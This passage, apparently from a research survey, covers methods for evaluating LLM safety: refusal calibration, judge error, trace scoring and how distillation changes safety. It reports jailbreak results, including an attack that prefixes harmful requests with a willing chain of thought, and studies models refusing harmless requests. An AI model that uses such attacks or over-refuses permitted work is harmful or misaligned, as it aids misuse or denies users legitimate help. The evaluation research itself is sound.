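The first ranking leaves out the second number in each line, which is a common problem. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 120 models and found that a model can score 99.3 out of 100 for safety while refusing one in three harmless queries. One-sided metrics can also mislead researchers who study reasoning. When Ri and colleagues turned thinking on, three of their four models became more likely to comply with both harmful and harmless requests. Thinking would seem to harm those three models if judged only by attack success rate, and to help them if judged only by over-refusal.

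A weighted version of Cal lets the evaluator depart from its equal weighting:

weighted Cal = w × harmful-refusal rate − (1 − w) × over-refusal rate

At w = 0.9, the gap nearly vanishes:

- o4-mini: 0.9 × 0.96 − 0.1 × 0.49 = 0.815
- GPT-4.1 Mini: 0.9 × 0.90 − 0.1 × 0.07 = 0.803

The two models tie at w = 0.875, where a point of harmful refusal counts seven times as much as a point of over-refusal. GPT-4.1 Mini scores higher below that weight, and o4-mini scores higher above it.

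The right w depends on how bad each error is, so no experiment can find it. A developer of a children's homework helper and a developer of a tool for security researchers could reasonably choose different values. The choice should also reflect how common each kind of request is. Suppose 1 in 100 sensitive requests is harmful and the refusal rates from the test hold in use. Out of 10,000 sensitive requests, o4-mini would refuse 6 more harmful ones than GPT-4.1 Mini, and about 4,160 more harmless ones. Choosing o4-mini would make sense only if answering one harmful request were worse than refusing about 700 harmless ones.

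High weights also give too much credit for refusing. At w = 0.9, a model that refuses everything scores 0.80, and only five of the 17 models in the 18-model study do better. In each of the other four reasoning and instruct pairs, the same variant scores higher at every weight the study tried, but the overall ranking at w = 0.9 correlates only weakly with the ranking by Cal (0.22). Deniz and colleagues reranked their models under six sets of priorities and 10,000 random sets of weights. Models mostly stayed in the same broad tier, but their order within a tier depended on the weights.

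### The judge

The 18-model study used GPT-4o-mini as its main judge, with instructions to count a reply as compliance if it answered the core question, even with warnings. To validate the labels, the researchers compared three judges, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, on 250 replies per run. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the reference labels, and one researcher checked 50 of them. The validation therefore mostly measures how well language models agree with one another.

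All three judges agreed on 69% to 74% of the replies. On those, their F1 score, which combines missed refusals and false alarms and is 1 when perfect, was 0.94. On the rest, the study took a majority vote and estimated an F1 of about 0.82. GPT-4o-mini was the weakest of the three, at 0.74 to 0.78. These figures pool all the models, so we can't tell from them whether the judge errs more on o4-mini than on GPT-4.1 Mini. The study acknowledges that the judge could err more on models that often give heavy disclaimers followed by partial help.

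The researchers recalculated Cal without the replies that GPT-4o-mini and Google's judge labelled differently. Cal changed by 0.015 on average and by 0.042 at most, and none of the conclusions about the pairs changed. Even if the scores of both variants in a pair had moved by 0.042 in opposite directions, the gap between them would have changed by only 0.084, too little to erase the four largest gaps. The disputed labels are therefore unlikely to explain those four gaps.

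However, the check can't detect mistakes that the judges share. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four safety judges with 6,642 human labels and found that, on some harmful behaviours, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. Accuracy also varied with the model being judged. One judge correctly labelled 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's replies to plain harmful requests and 58% of a larger Gemma model's. Another automated judge had already flagged all of these replies as harmful, which made them harder to judge than usual, so accuracy would be higher in an ordinary test. Even so, the variation between models suggests that a judge may also be more accurate on one variant than on another.

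Two judges can agree on most replies and still produce different compliance rates. In *MUSE* (2026), GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 gave the same label to 83.7% of 190 replies, but the compliance rate was 12.1% with GPT-4o as judge and 4.7% with GPT-5.2. In all 14 disagreements about whether a reply fully complied, GPT-4o was the judge that labelled it compliant. Rules for combining judges can also favour one label. Ri and colleagues use four classifiers and count a two-two tie as compliance, so a variant that writes more ambiguous replies will look more compliant.

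The choice of judge can matter a lot. The 18-model study also used keyword scoring on one run, searching for typical refusal phrases. The table gives the reasoning model's Cal minus the instruct model's under each method.

| Pair (reasoning / instruct) | Language-model judge, three runs | Keywords, one run |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 / V3 | +0.17 | +0.06 |
| QwQ 32B / Qwen 2.5 72B | +0.03 | −0.14 |
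| o4-mini / GPT-4.1 Mini | −0.36 | −0.30 |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking / Instruct | −0.22 | −0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash / 2.0 Flash | −0.13 | −0.13 |

When the scoring method changes, the QwQ gap reverses direction, R1's advantage shrinks by about two thirds and the Qwen3 gap nearly doubles. Keyword scoring is probably the worse method, since a reply can contain an apology or a warning and still answer the question. For GPT-5 Mini, it gives a harmful-refusal rate of 96% and an over-refusal rate of 78%, compared with 60% and 3% from the language-model judge. An error that is large for one model and small for another produces a false gap between them. The OpenAI and Gemini gaps barely change with the method, which is some evidence that they are real.

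A judge that is much worse on one variant can reverse a real difference. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judge's labels put it 12.7 points behind, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. The judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones (h − f was 0.09, compared with 0.38 for Qwen). Correcting both scores with one shared estimate of the judge's error rates put Gemma 33 points behind. Using separate human labels for each model recovered the right direction but overstated Gemma's lead. Fiedler recommends reporting h − f for each model, along with the difference between them and its confidence interval. If that difference is large, the evaluator should make a weaker claim.

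### The trace, the answer and missing answers

A reasoning model produces a trace and a final answer, both of which a judge could score, while an instruct model produces only an answer. Latif and colleagues define three safety scores for responses to harmful requests. For the Ans score, the judge assesses only the final answer. For the Any score, the judge assesses the trace and the answer separately, and the response counts as unsafe if either is unsafe. For the Full score, the judge assesses the whole output at once.

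For an instruct model, Any is the same as Ans because there is no trace. For a reasoning model, Any adds a second chance to fail, so if the model already looks less safe than its instruct variant, Any can only widen the gap. For Qwen3 with 8 billion weights, the choice of score changes the conclusion about whether thinking makes the model less safe. Turning thinking on raised its unsafe rate by 1.7 points under Ans, which could be chance. Under Any, the increase was at least 5.2 points at every size tested, and clearly not chance.

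Both answers are valid. If users can read the trace, as they can with open models, harmful instructions in it are a failure even if the model then refuses. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that described ways to get mace past airport security in its trace and then refused to help. If the developer hides the trace, Ans is closer to what users receive. The evaluator should choose according to how people will use the model, and report trace failures separately so that they aren't counted as unsafe answers.

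Scoring traces also introduces more errors. Wu and colleagues tested 18 guard models, which developers train to detect unsafe text, and most did worse on traces than on answers. The best model on traces had an F1 of 84% on traces and 86% on answers, while Qwen3Guard-8B had 76% on traces and 84% on answers. The reference labels came mainly from three other language models, so these scores partly measure agreement with those models. *ReasoningShield* (2025) reports the same weakness in earlier moderation tools. Under Any, these extra errors affect only the reasoning variant.

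Reasoning models may also fail to give an answer at all. VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model from Weibo, gave a recorded answer to only 63.8% of AILuminate's 1,200 prompts, while every other model in the same audit answered at least 94%. Its unsafe rate depends on what the evaluator does with the gaps:

- Leaving out missing answers: 140 unsafe out of about 766, or 18.3%
- Counting missing answers as safe: 140 out of 1,200, or 11.7%
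- Counting missing answers as unsafe: about 574 out of 1,200, or 47.8%

The small instruct models in the audit had unsafe rates of 10.8% to 21.8%, so the choice of rule could make VibeThinker-3B look almost as safe as the best of them or far less safe than the worst. Latif and colleagues report the 18.3% alongside the share of prompts answered, and point out that a missing answer is not a refusal. This is better than the second rule, but it still assumes that the missing answers would have resembled the recorded ones, which might be wrong if the prompts that led to very long traces were also the difficult ones. On harmless prompts, counting missing answers as refusals inflates the over-refusal rate.

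### Token limits, temperature and repeated attempts

The 18-model study capped instruct models at 500 tokens and reasoning models at 4,000. Equal caps would not have been fair either, because each variant needs enough space to finish its answer. A 500-token limit probably has little effect on whether a judge sees a refusal, because refusals usually come early. It matters more when the judge looks for harmful detail, since an instruct model cut off at 500 tokens has less space to provide any. Latif and colleagues compared Qwen3's two modes under the same limit, and the models still answered at least 98% of prompts with thinking on.

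Temperature can also affect one variant more than another. In the 18-model study's rerun at a temperature of 0.7, R1's over-refusal rate doubled, while Cal changed by at most 0.05 in the other four models tested. The gap between o4-mini and GPT-4.1 Mini narrowed only from 0.36 to 0.30. R1's increase is based on 50 harmless prompts and is about twice its standard error. It was also the largest change among the ten refusal rates in the rerun, so part of it may be chance.

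Temperature 0 doesn't guarantee repeatable results. Latif and colleagues tested VibeThinker-3B and three retrained versions of it twice at temperature 0, with the same recorded settings, but the models ranked differently each time. One retrained version was 3.0 points less safe than the original in the first test and 5.5 points safer in the second. They based their main results on eight responses per prompt instead.

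Both variants also need the same number of attempts per prompt and the same rule for combining the results. Some researchers count a prompt as a failure if any attempt produces an unsafe reply. If the chance of an unsafe reply is p, the chance of at least one in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published comparison that allowed one method 392 attempts and the other only one. With 392 attempts, a 1% chance of an unsafe reply per attempt becomes a 98% chance that the prompt counts as a failure.

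### The prompts

The mix of prompts can decide which variant looks safer. In the 18-model study, QwQ refused 29% of requests for misinformation and 86% of requests about chemical and biological weapons, while o4-mini refused 84% of the misinformation requests and 57% of the weapons requests. Adding misinformation requests to the test would therefore favour o4-mini, and adding weapons requests would do the opposite.

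Most of the family gaps, including those of the OpenAI and Qwen3 pairs, shrank or changed sign on the study's smaller set, which used real user queries as its harmless half. The Gemini gap disappeared, and R1's advantage over V3 fell from 0.17 to 0.08. The exception was QwQ, whose lead over Qwen 2.5 grew from 0.03 to 0.20.

The study's standard error of about 0.14 for each Cal on this set is the worst case, in which a model refuses half the prompts in each category. For a model that refuses 96% of harmful requests and 4% of harmless ones, the standard error is closer to 0.06. The result for o4-mini is therefore fairly informative. It answered all 25 harmless queries, which would be very unlikely if its true over-refusal rate on such queries were much above 11%, and its rate on the benchmark prompts was 49%.

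The set doesn't show that reasoning and instruct models are equally safe in ordinary use. Its harmful prompts came from HarmBench, like the main test's, so none were requests from real users. Those 25 prompts also seem to have been easier than average, and a test can't separate models that nearly all get nearly every prompt right. V3 refused 78% of harmful requests in the main test but must have refused at least 88% here to reach its Cal of 0.88.

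### Checks to run before looking for a cause

1. Report both refusal rates for each variant, and the value of w at which their ranking flips.
2. Ask people to label a sample of replies from each variant without knowing which model wrote them. Use the labels to estimate the judge's two error rates for each variant.
3. Score the replies again with a judge from another developer. Count how often the judges disagree on each variant, and check whether the gap keeps its direction.
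4. Compare final answers first, and report unsafe traces separately.
5. Count missing and cut-off answers for each variant. Calculate the gap with all of them treated as safe, then with all of them treated as unsafe.
6. Repeat the test at each developer's recommended temperature, with several responses per prompt and the same number for both variants.
7. Calculate the gap for each category of prompt, and again on a second set of prompts from a different source.

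## Comparing released distilled models with their teachers and starting checkpoints

Distilled models look like a natural experiment, in which someone other than the investigator changes one factor and leaves the others roughly alone. DeepSeek's six R1 students write traces much like their teacher's, but they never went through its RL. If a student were as safe as R1, imitating the traces would be enough to produce R1's safety. If it were much less safe, the missing RL would be an obvious possible cause.

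### R1, its student and V3

*When does chain-of-thought improve safety?* uses this reasoning to explain why R1 has a better Cal than V3. It compares both models with R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a student with 32 billion weights.

| Model | Harmful-refusal rate | Over-refusal rate | Cal |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (RL with a safety reward) | 85% | 8% | 0.77 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (SFT only) | 65% | 8% | 0.57 |
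| V3 (instruct model) | 78% | 23% | 0.55 |

The student and V3 have almost the same Cal but make different errors. The student complies with 35% of harmful requests and rarely refuses harmless ones, while V3 complies with 22% of harmful requests and refuses nearly a quarter of harmless ones. A developer would need to make the student refuse more often and V3 less often. The student's traces were also about a third longer than R1's, so it did not lack reasoning.

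The researchers conclude that R1's advantage "requires GRPO reinforcement learning, not supervised imitation of reasoning traces". They suggest three reasons. R1's safety reward also covered its traces. GRPO scored R1's own responses, whereas supervised fine-tuning only trained the student to copy responses it was given. GRPO also penalises a model for drifting too far from a reference model, which the researchers think preserved the base model's calibration.

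The comparison doesn't test these reasons separately, and the third is doubtful. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the company replaced the reference model with the latest version of the model every 400 steps in the first RL stage and kept most of the same settings in the second. The penalty therefore held R1 close to a recent copy of itself, which could be far from its base model.

### How large the gap is

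R1's score of 0.77 comes from a single run. Its average over three runs was 0.71, which reduces its lead over the student from 0.20 to 0.14. The researchers say 0.14 is the smallest difference their test can reliably detect, and they treated a 0.13 gap between the two Gemini models as indistinguishable from zero.

The lead is still probably real. Treating the prompts as independent samples gives rough 95% intervals of 0.06 to 0.34 for the single-run gap and 0.02 to 0.26 for the other. But both comparisons are imperfect, because the first relies on one run of each model and the second compares R1's average over three sets of prompts with the student's score on one.

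Using R1's averages leaves its harmful-refusal rate at 85% but raises its over-refusal rate from 8% to 14%. On these figures, the student refuses a smaller share of both harmful and harmless requests than R1, so part of the gap may reflect a lower general tendency to refuse rather than a worse ability to identify harmful requests.

### What else separates teacher and student

R1 and the student differ in much more than RL. R1 is a mixture-of-experts model about 20 times the student's size. *SAFECHAIN* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lists the student's starting checkpoint as Qwen2.5-32B, a dense base model from Alibaba. The gap in Cal could therefore come from pretraining, size or architecture.

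The 18-model study acknowledges the difference in size and offers V3 as an indirect control. V3 is as large as R1 and shares its base, yet scores no better than the student, so size can't be the whole explanation for R1's score. But this doesn't show that a model with 32 billion weights would have reached 0.77 if DeepSeek had given it R1's RL.

It is also harder to credit RL in general, because DeepSeek used RL to train V3 too. The researchers point out that o4-mini and Qwen3 235B Thinking probably went through RL and still have poor Cal scores, and they suggest that the reward matters more than the use of RL. This is more plausible than the claim about GRPO, because DeepSeek also used GRPO to train R1-Zero, with no safety reward.

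The training data is a further problem. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a set of 804,745 examples, and given its size, this is almost certainly the set used to train the students. About 78% of the examples cover mathematics, code, science and logic. DeepSeek generated the reasoning traces for these with a checkpoint from the end of the first RL stage, before the stage that introduced the safety reward. Most of the remaining examples came from V3's training data or from V3 itself.

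The student therefore had little chance to learn how the finished R1 reasons about harmful requests. Even a student that imitated this data perfectly might have ended up less safe than R1. The result shows that SFT on this mixture did not reproduce R1's safety, but it does not show that SFT can't.

### QwQ as a closer contrast

QwQ 32B is a better check on the effect of size than V3, because it has the same number of weights as the student and comes from the Qwen family. Its average Cal is 0.74, with a harmful-refusal rate of 78% and an over-refusal rate of 4%, so a Qwen model of this size can evidently score much higher than the student's 0.57. The gap of 0.17 is again uncertain, since QwQ scored only 0.69 in a single run in which R1 scored 0.77.

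But the two models may not share a starting checkpoint. Jiang and colleagues list Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct as the starting checkpoint of QwQ-32B-Preview, an earlier release. If the later QwQ 32B also started from it, QwQ already had the refusal training of an instruct model, which the student's base model lacked. QwQ's refusal rates are close to those of Qwen 2.5 72B, an instruct model that refused 75% of harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones. QwQ may have kept refusal behavior that an instruct model had already learned, in which case we can infer little about RL from its high Cal.

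Starting from an instruct model doesn't guarantee a safe result either. NovaSky-AI trained the reasoning model Sky-T1 from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the same checkpoint used for the QwQ preview. Jiang and colleagues tested both on StrongReject, a set of 310 harmful requests, using the safety classifier Llama-Guard as judge. The QwQ preview responded safely to 97.1% of the requests and Sky-T1 to 51.4%, about the same as R1-Distill-Qwen-32B at 50.5%. Since the QwQ preview and Sky-T1 started with identical weights, the difference between them must come from what their developers did afterward.

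### Where the students started

The table lists R1 and the six original students, with each model's starting checkpoint and the share of its responses that Jiang and colleagues found safe at temperature 0. WildJailbreak's prompts, unlike StrongReject's, use tactics such as role-play to get past a model's safety training.

| Model | Starting checkpoint | Safe on StrongReject | Safe on WildJailbreak |
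|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 19.2% | 48.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.4% | 49.6% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 46.6% | 48.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | 42.8% | 54.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 50.5% | 57.2% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 55.3% | 67.2% |
| R1 | DeepSeek-V3-Base | 84.7% | 62.8% |

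R1 is far safer than every student on StrongReject, but not on WildJailbreak. Its safety score on WildJailbreak is less than 6 points above the 32-billion-weight student's and 4 points below the largest student's, and with 250 prompts either difference could be due to chance. R1's extra training seems to help mainly with undisguised requests. Neither set includes harmless prompts, so these results can't show whether R1 also refuses more of those.

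Jiang and colleagues conclude that safety improves with size within this family. The trend is fairly clear among the Qwen students but harder to interpret for the two largest models, because the largest student is the only one that began as an instruct model, and R1 was trained with RL as well as having far more weights.

The second column shows the checkpoint each student started from. This is the right baseline for measuring how distillation changed a model's safety, because the student and the checkpoint share all earlier training. Five of the six students started from base models, which had little safety training to lose. For example, DeepSeek trained R1-Distill-Llama-8B and Meta trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from the same base model. If the student is less safe than the Instruct model, Meta's recipe produced a safer model than DeepSeek's, but distillation may not have removed any safety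 training.

### The student that began as an instruct model

R1-Distill-Llama-70B is the exception because its starting checkpoint had already been through Meta's safety training. Comparing the two models can therefore show whether distillation weakened the effects of that training.

Jiang and colleagues collected responses from both models on StrongReject and WildJailbreak and used Llama-Guard's flags to select 350 pairs. GPT-4o, used as the judge, rated the original Llama model's response safer in 45.7% of pairs and the student's safer in 32.3%, with no winner in the other 22%. The difference is modest but unlikely to be due to chance. These percentages apply only to the selected pairs, so they don't measure how often either model responds unsafely to ordinary harmful requests.

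The researchers also compared the student with Llama-3.1-70B, the base model behind Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and found the student safer in 76.6% of pairs. They suggest that the student kept some of the benefit of the instruct model's safety training. This seems likely, though learning from V3's data could also have helped.

Li and colleagues measured a much larger decline in the same student, using prompts designed to weaken its resistance. They rewrote each harmful request as the opening of a willing train of thought and appended it to the user's prompt. On AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the attack success rate was 7.9% for the instruct model and 58.6% for the student.

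Two features of the test may exaggerate this difference. Li and colleagues score traces as well as answers, which counts against the student. They also name Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as the student's starting checkpoint, whereas Jiang and colleagues name Llama-3.3. If Jiang and colleagues are right and Li and colleagues tested Llama-3.1, the 7.9% figure is for a close relative of the starting checkpoint. Still, neither problem seems likely to explain most of the 51-point gap.

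Li and colleagues' comparisons are more mixed than their summary, which describes a "systematic degradation of safety alignment" through distillation. Under the same type of attack, the student from the Qwen2.5-32B base was safer than its starting checkpoint, and the students from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen2.5-14B showed little improvement. This is roughly what one would expect if distillation gave every student a middling level of safety, which is a gain for some base models and a loss for a well-trained instruct model.

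A newer student, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, fits that account less well. It learned from a later version of R1, and Li and colleagues describe its starting checkpoint as the instruction-tuned Qwen3-8B. A stronger version of the attack on SORRY-Bench succeeded 9.0% of the time against this student, compared with 16.1% against Qwen3-8B with thinking on. This suggests that distillation doesn't always make an instruct model less safe, although the newer student also had a different teacher and presumably different data.

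### Two distillation recipes

Deniz and colleagues compared models that different developers had distilled from the same two families, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B. DeepSeek used its own method, and the developer of the Cogito models used IDA. DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Llama-8B scored 2.6 out of 100 for adversarial robustness, compared with 56.9 for Llama-3.1-8B. IDA reduced the Llama model's robustness only moderately and improved the Qwen model's.

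The adversarial robustness tests measure how well a model does language tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive, after someone has altered the wording to mislead it. They do not measure refusals. Four of the five tasks have two possible answers and the other has three, so random guessing would score above 33. The student's score of 2.6 suggests that it often gave no usable answer, although misleading wording can also push a model below chance. The student may have run past the 2,048-token limit or ignored the required format. A score on the unaltered versions of the tasks would help settle this.

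Deniz and colleagues have a different explanation. DeepSeek's students learned only from text that the teacher had written and never received corrections on their own output. In theory, this makes a student overconfident, so that small changes to a prompt can flip its answer. As evidence, they compared the internal states of original and distilled models at the end of 50 prompts. The similarity was 0.09 for the R1-distilled Llama model and 0.83 for the IDA model, where 1 means the states point in the same direction and 0 means they are unrelated.

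DeepSeek's recipe clearly changed the model more. But a model's state at the end of a prompt largely reflects the word it is about to write, so a model about to start a reasoning trace would differ from one about to answer even if it were not overconfident. Learning from R1 doesn't always cause the collapse either, since the newer student based on Qwen3-8B scored 65.6 for robustness.

Other scores from the same tests are more relevant to refusals. The table includes a later version of R1 than the one the Llama student was distilled from. A higher over-refusal score means the model refused fewer harmless requests.

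| Model | Safety alignment score | Over-refusal score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6 | 90.3 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 73.4 | 89.2 |
| R1 (later version) | 97.4 | 91.5 |

The student is over 20 points worse than the other two models on harmful prompts and about the same on harmless ones. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B showed the same pattern when compared with R1 in the single run of the 18-model study. The pattern therefore appears in two students of different sizes and families, with different prompts and judges.

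However, the model Deniz and colleagues tested in the first row is almost certainly the instruct version of Llama-3.1-8B, since a safety score of 96.6 would be extraordinary for a base model. Jiang and colleagues list the base version as the student's starting checkpoint, so the 23-point difference compares DeepSeek's training with Meta's.

### Behaviour other than refusing harmful requests

Safety can also cover privacy, bias and other behaviour, and a distilled model can get worse at some of these without getting worse at all of them. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) compared distilled reasoning models with instruct models and averaged the results within each group.

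| Behaviour | Instruct models | Distilled models |
|---|---|---|
| Reveals private data after examples that encourage it | 96.5% | 49.7% |
| Gives stereotyped responses under neutral instructions | 4.9% | 10.5% |
| Refuses to judge ordinary moral scenarios | 0.5% | 32.0% |
| Declines questions about events after its training | 24.5% | 8.2% |

The distilled models were better at protecting private data, worse on stereotypes, and far more likely to refuse a harmless moral question, but less likely to decline questions they could not answer reliably. A general loss of willingness to refuse can't explain all of these changes. On HADES, a set of harmful prompts, the safety score fell from 80% for an instruct model to 20% for a distilled one, which does fit the refusal results above.

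Kini and colleagues say their comparisons show what happens when developers convert an instruct model into a reasoning model, but at least one of their pairs doesn't fit that description. They compare R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, although the student started from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, according to Jiang and colleagues. Distillation therefore couldn't have removed the instruct model's safety training, because the student never had it. For the same reason, Kini and colleagues' measure of how far the student's outputs "drifted" from the instruct model's doesn't measure change from the student's starting point.

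They also treat distillation and SFT on reasoning traces as separate methods, although DeepSeek trained its students by SFT on such traces. Models in their SFT group refused 82.7% of the harmless moral questions, compared with 32.0% in the distillation group. Students trained in broadly the same way can evidently behave very differently, presumably because their training data and starting checkpoints differ.

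### Why the comparisons remain observational

Even with confounders present, the released students show that a model can write traces in R1's style and still be much less safe than R1 on undisguised harmful requests. The gap was 20 points in the 18-model study, 34 points for the same student on StrongReject, and 24 points for the Llama student in the tests by Deniz and colleagues. A teacher's safety results may not carry over to its student, so a distilled model needs its own safety tests before use.

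The same evidence shows that imitating R1-style traces is not enough to reproduce R1's safety. The 18-model study claims that RL is necessary, which would also require evidence that SFT fails when the examples include good reasoning about harmful requests. DeepSeek's distilled models are not evidence of this if, as seems likely, their traces came from a checkpoint that had not yet been trained with the safety reward.

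R1-Distill-Llama-70B comes closest to isolating the effect of distillation, because the original Llama model shares its size, architecture and earlier training. But DeepSeek's training changed several things at once. The student learned to write traces, saw hundreds of thousands of mathematics and coding problems, and may have seen few examples of refusal. Kini and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning unintentionally weakened the safety of aligned models, so the traces may not have caused the decline. The comparison also mixes the training effect with the runtime effect. Separating these influences would take a controlled distillation experiment from the same Llama checkpoint.

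## Running a controlled distillation experiment

To test whether R1's traces made R1-Distill-Llama-70B less safe, an investigator would train several copies of the Llama model it started from, using the same prompts but different responses for each copy. Each copy, with its training, is one arm of the experiment, and any two arms compared should differ in only one respect.

### The procedure

1. Fix one starting checkpoint. An instruct model that already refuses harmful requests is the best choice, because a base model has little refusal training to lose.
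2. Fix the prompts. They should include harmful requests, harmless requests on sensitive subjects and ordinary tasks. If a teacher's response to one prompt is unusable, drop that prompt from every arm.
3. Change one property of the training responses, such as whether they include traces or which teacher wrote them.
4. Match the training budget. A response with a trace can be many times longer than one without, so equal numbers of examples mean unequal numbers of tokens. One solution is to train the short-answer arm twice, once with the same number of passes over the data as the trace arm and once with enough extra passes to match its tokens.
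5. Repeat each arm with several random seeds, which control chance elements of training such as the order of the examples.
6. Evaluate every arm with the same test prompts, judge, template and temperature, and with a token limit that leaves room for the longest traces. Test any student trained on traces a second time with its trace suppressed.

### The arms and what they isolate

The numbers in this table are invented. "Teacher A" and "Teacher B" are two reasoning models.

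| Arm (invented results) | Harmful-refusal rate | Over-refusal rate | Cal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 80% | 10% | 0.70 |
| Teacher A's short answers | 76% | 14% | 0.62 |
| Teacher A's answers with traces | 68% | 12% | 0.56 |
| The same student, tested without its trace | 64% | 16% | 0.48 |
| Teacher A's answers with traces, safety examples replaced by ordinary tasks | 50% | 8% | 0.42 |
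| Teacher B's answers with traces | 76% | 12% | 0.64 |
| RL from the same checkpoint | 84% | 14% | 0.70 |

Cal fell from 0.70 to 0.56 in the student trained with traces and to 0.62 in the student trained on short answers. Fine-tuning on this teacher's answers therefore accounts for 0.08 of the 0.14 fall, and adding the traces accounts for the other 0.06. Without the short-answer student, an investigator might attribute the whole fall to the traces. The 0.06 drop combines a training effect of −0.14 (0.48 − 0.62) with a runtime effect of +0.08 (0.56 − 0.48), so switching off the trace in the trace-trained student would lower its Cal further, to 0.48.

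In the other arms, replacing the safety examples lowered Cal by 0.14, the amount those examples had contributed. Changing the teacher raised it by 0.08. RL left Cal unchanged but raised both refusal rates by 4 points, so the model refused more often without getting better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

The prompts can't stay fixed in the arm without safety examples, but replacing each safety example with a non-safety one at least keeps the dataset the same size.

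### A template from research on capability

*When Does Reasoning Matter?* (Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef et al., 2025) compared training on short answers with training on reasoning traces at a large scale, though it measured capability and not safety. The teacher, a hybrid model called Qwen3-235B-A22B, answered about 1.6 million prompts twice, once with thinking on and once with thinking off. The researchers then trained five Qwen2.5 base models, with 0.5 to 14 billion weights, on one set of answers, the other, or a mixture, without RL. On mathematics and open-ended questions, students with 3 billion weights trained on traces performed nearly as well as students with 14 billion trained on short answers. Traces helped less consistently on general multiple-choice questions.

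For safety research, the design would need an instruct checkpoint in place of the base models, among other changes. Boizard and colleagues also gave the untrained models three worked examples in each test prompt and the trained students none. This is reasonable for base models, which follow instructions poorly, but it means the untrained arm isn't strictly comparable with the others.

A hybrid teacher writes a new answer in each mode, so the two datasets differ in their answers as well as their traces. On a sensitive prompt, the teacher might refuse in one mode and comply in the other. A third dataset, made by deleting the traces from the thinking-on responses, solves this problem. Comparing a student trained on it with one trained on the full responses isolates the effect of the traces, because the final answers in both datasets are identical.

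They found that, at equal training compute, some other mixture or model size always did at least as well as training purely on traces, so part of the benefit of traces may come from more training. When they mixed the two kinds of answer, students switched abruptly to writing traces once traces made up more than half of the examples. An investigator should therefore record how often each student writes a trace during the test.

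### SafeChain's comparison

Jiang and colleagues ran a safety experiment close to this design, but it lacks an important arm. They took 50,000 instructions from WildJailbreak and had R1-Distill-Llama-70B write five responses to each, with traces. They kept an instruction only if Llama-Guard judged all five responses safe, then picked one of the five at random, which produced SafeChain, a training set of 40,000 examples. A comparison set paired the same instructions with safe answers from GPT-3.5, which writes no traces. They fine-tuned two R1 students on each set.

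| Student and training data | Safe on StrongReject | Safe on WildJailbreak | Coding score (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, no further training | 36.4% | 49.6% | 39.3% |
| With GPT-3.5's answers | 95.2% | 96.8% | 14.5% |
| With R1-Distill-Llama-70B's traces | 53.4% | 61.2% | 39.6% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, no further training | 46.6% | 48.8% | 40.4% |
| With GPT-3.5's answers | 98.1% | 97.2% | 17.4% |
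| With R1-Distill-Llama-70B's traces | 62.3% | 62.8% | 40.5% |

This comparison can't establish that traces make poor safety training, because the two sets of responses differ both in which model wrote them and in whether they include traces. Jiang and colleagues attribute the gap to the model, pointing to GPT-3.5's strict moderation. Separating the two explanations would require another run, in which the Qwen student is trained on R1-Distill-Llama-70B's own answers to the same instructions with the traces deleted. A StrongReject score close to 95% would mean that the format explains the gap, while a score near 53% would mean that the model that wrote the responses does.

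The students may also have stopped reasoning after training on GPT-3.5's answers. Their coding scores fell by more than half, as expected if they no longer write reasoning traces. The same researchers found that the original students answer far more safely when forced to skip the trace, so part of the gap could come from skipping it at runtime. The safety tests also contained no harmless requests, so they could not detect over-refusal.

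Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *THINKSAFE*, come close to supplying the missing arm. In their method, a frozen copy of the student writes the student's training responses. For harmful prompts, they tell the copy that the prompt is harmful and to refuse it, then leave this instruction out of the training data. In one variation, they deleted the traces from the refusals but kept those on harmless prompts. The table gives their safety average, which combines harmful-response rates on three benchmarks with an over-refusal rate on a fourth. Lower is better.

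| Student | Before training | Refusals with traces | Refusals without traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 43.7 | 29.5 | 44.4 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 39.1 | 19.1 | 33.7 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 48.2 | 29.6 | 27.0 |

For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, deleting the traces eliminated the entire improvement. In SafeChain's comparison, the same student did far better when trained on responses without traces. Traces evidently aren't bad for safety training in general, so SafeChain's gap probably arose because GPT-3.5 wrote the responses without traces or because the students stopped reasoning altogether. But the two experiments aren't equivalent, because Lee and colleagues' students had to learn to reason on harmless prompts and skip reasoning on harmful ones, which may be harder than learning never to reason. Qwen3-0.6B did slightly better without the traces, perhaps because its developer had already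 trained it to answer both with and without reasoning.

### Changing what the traces contain

Traces also vary in how they discuss a harmful request. In *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2026; preprint 2025), Zhang, Loye and colleagues trained four reasoning models on several kinds of trace. Each training set had 1,000 safe responses to harmful questions in jailbreak templates, plus answers to 100 harmless requests. The table shows results for two of the four models, with attack success averaged over plain harmful requests and two jailbreak methods.

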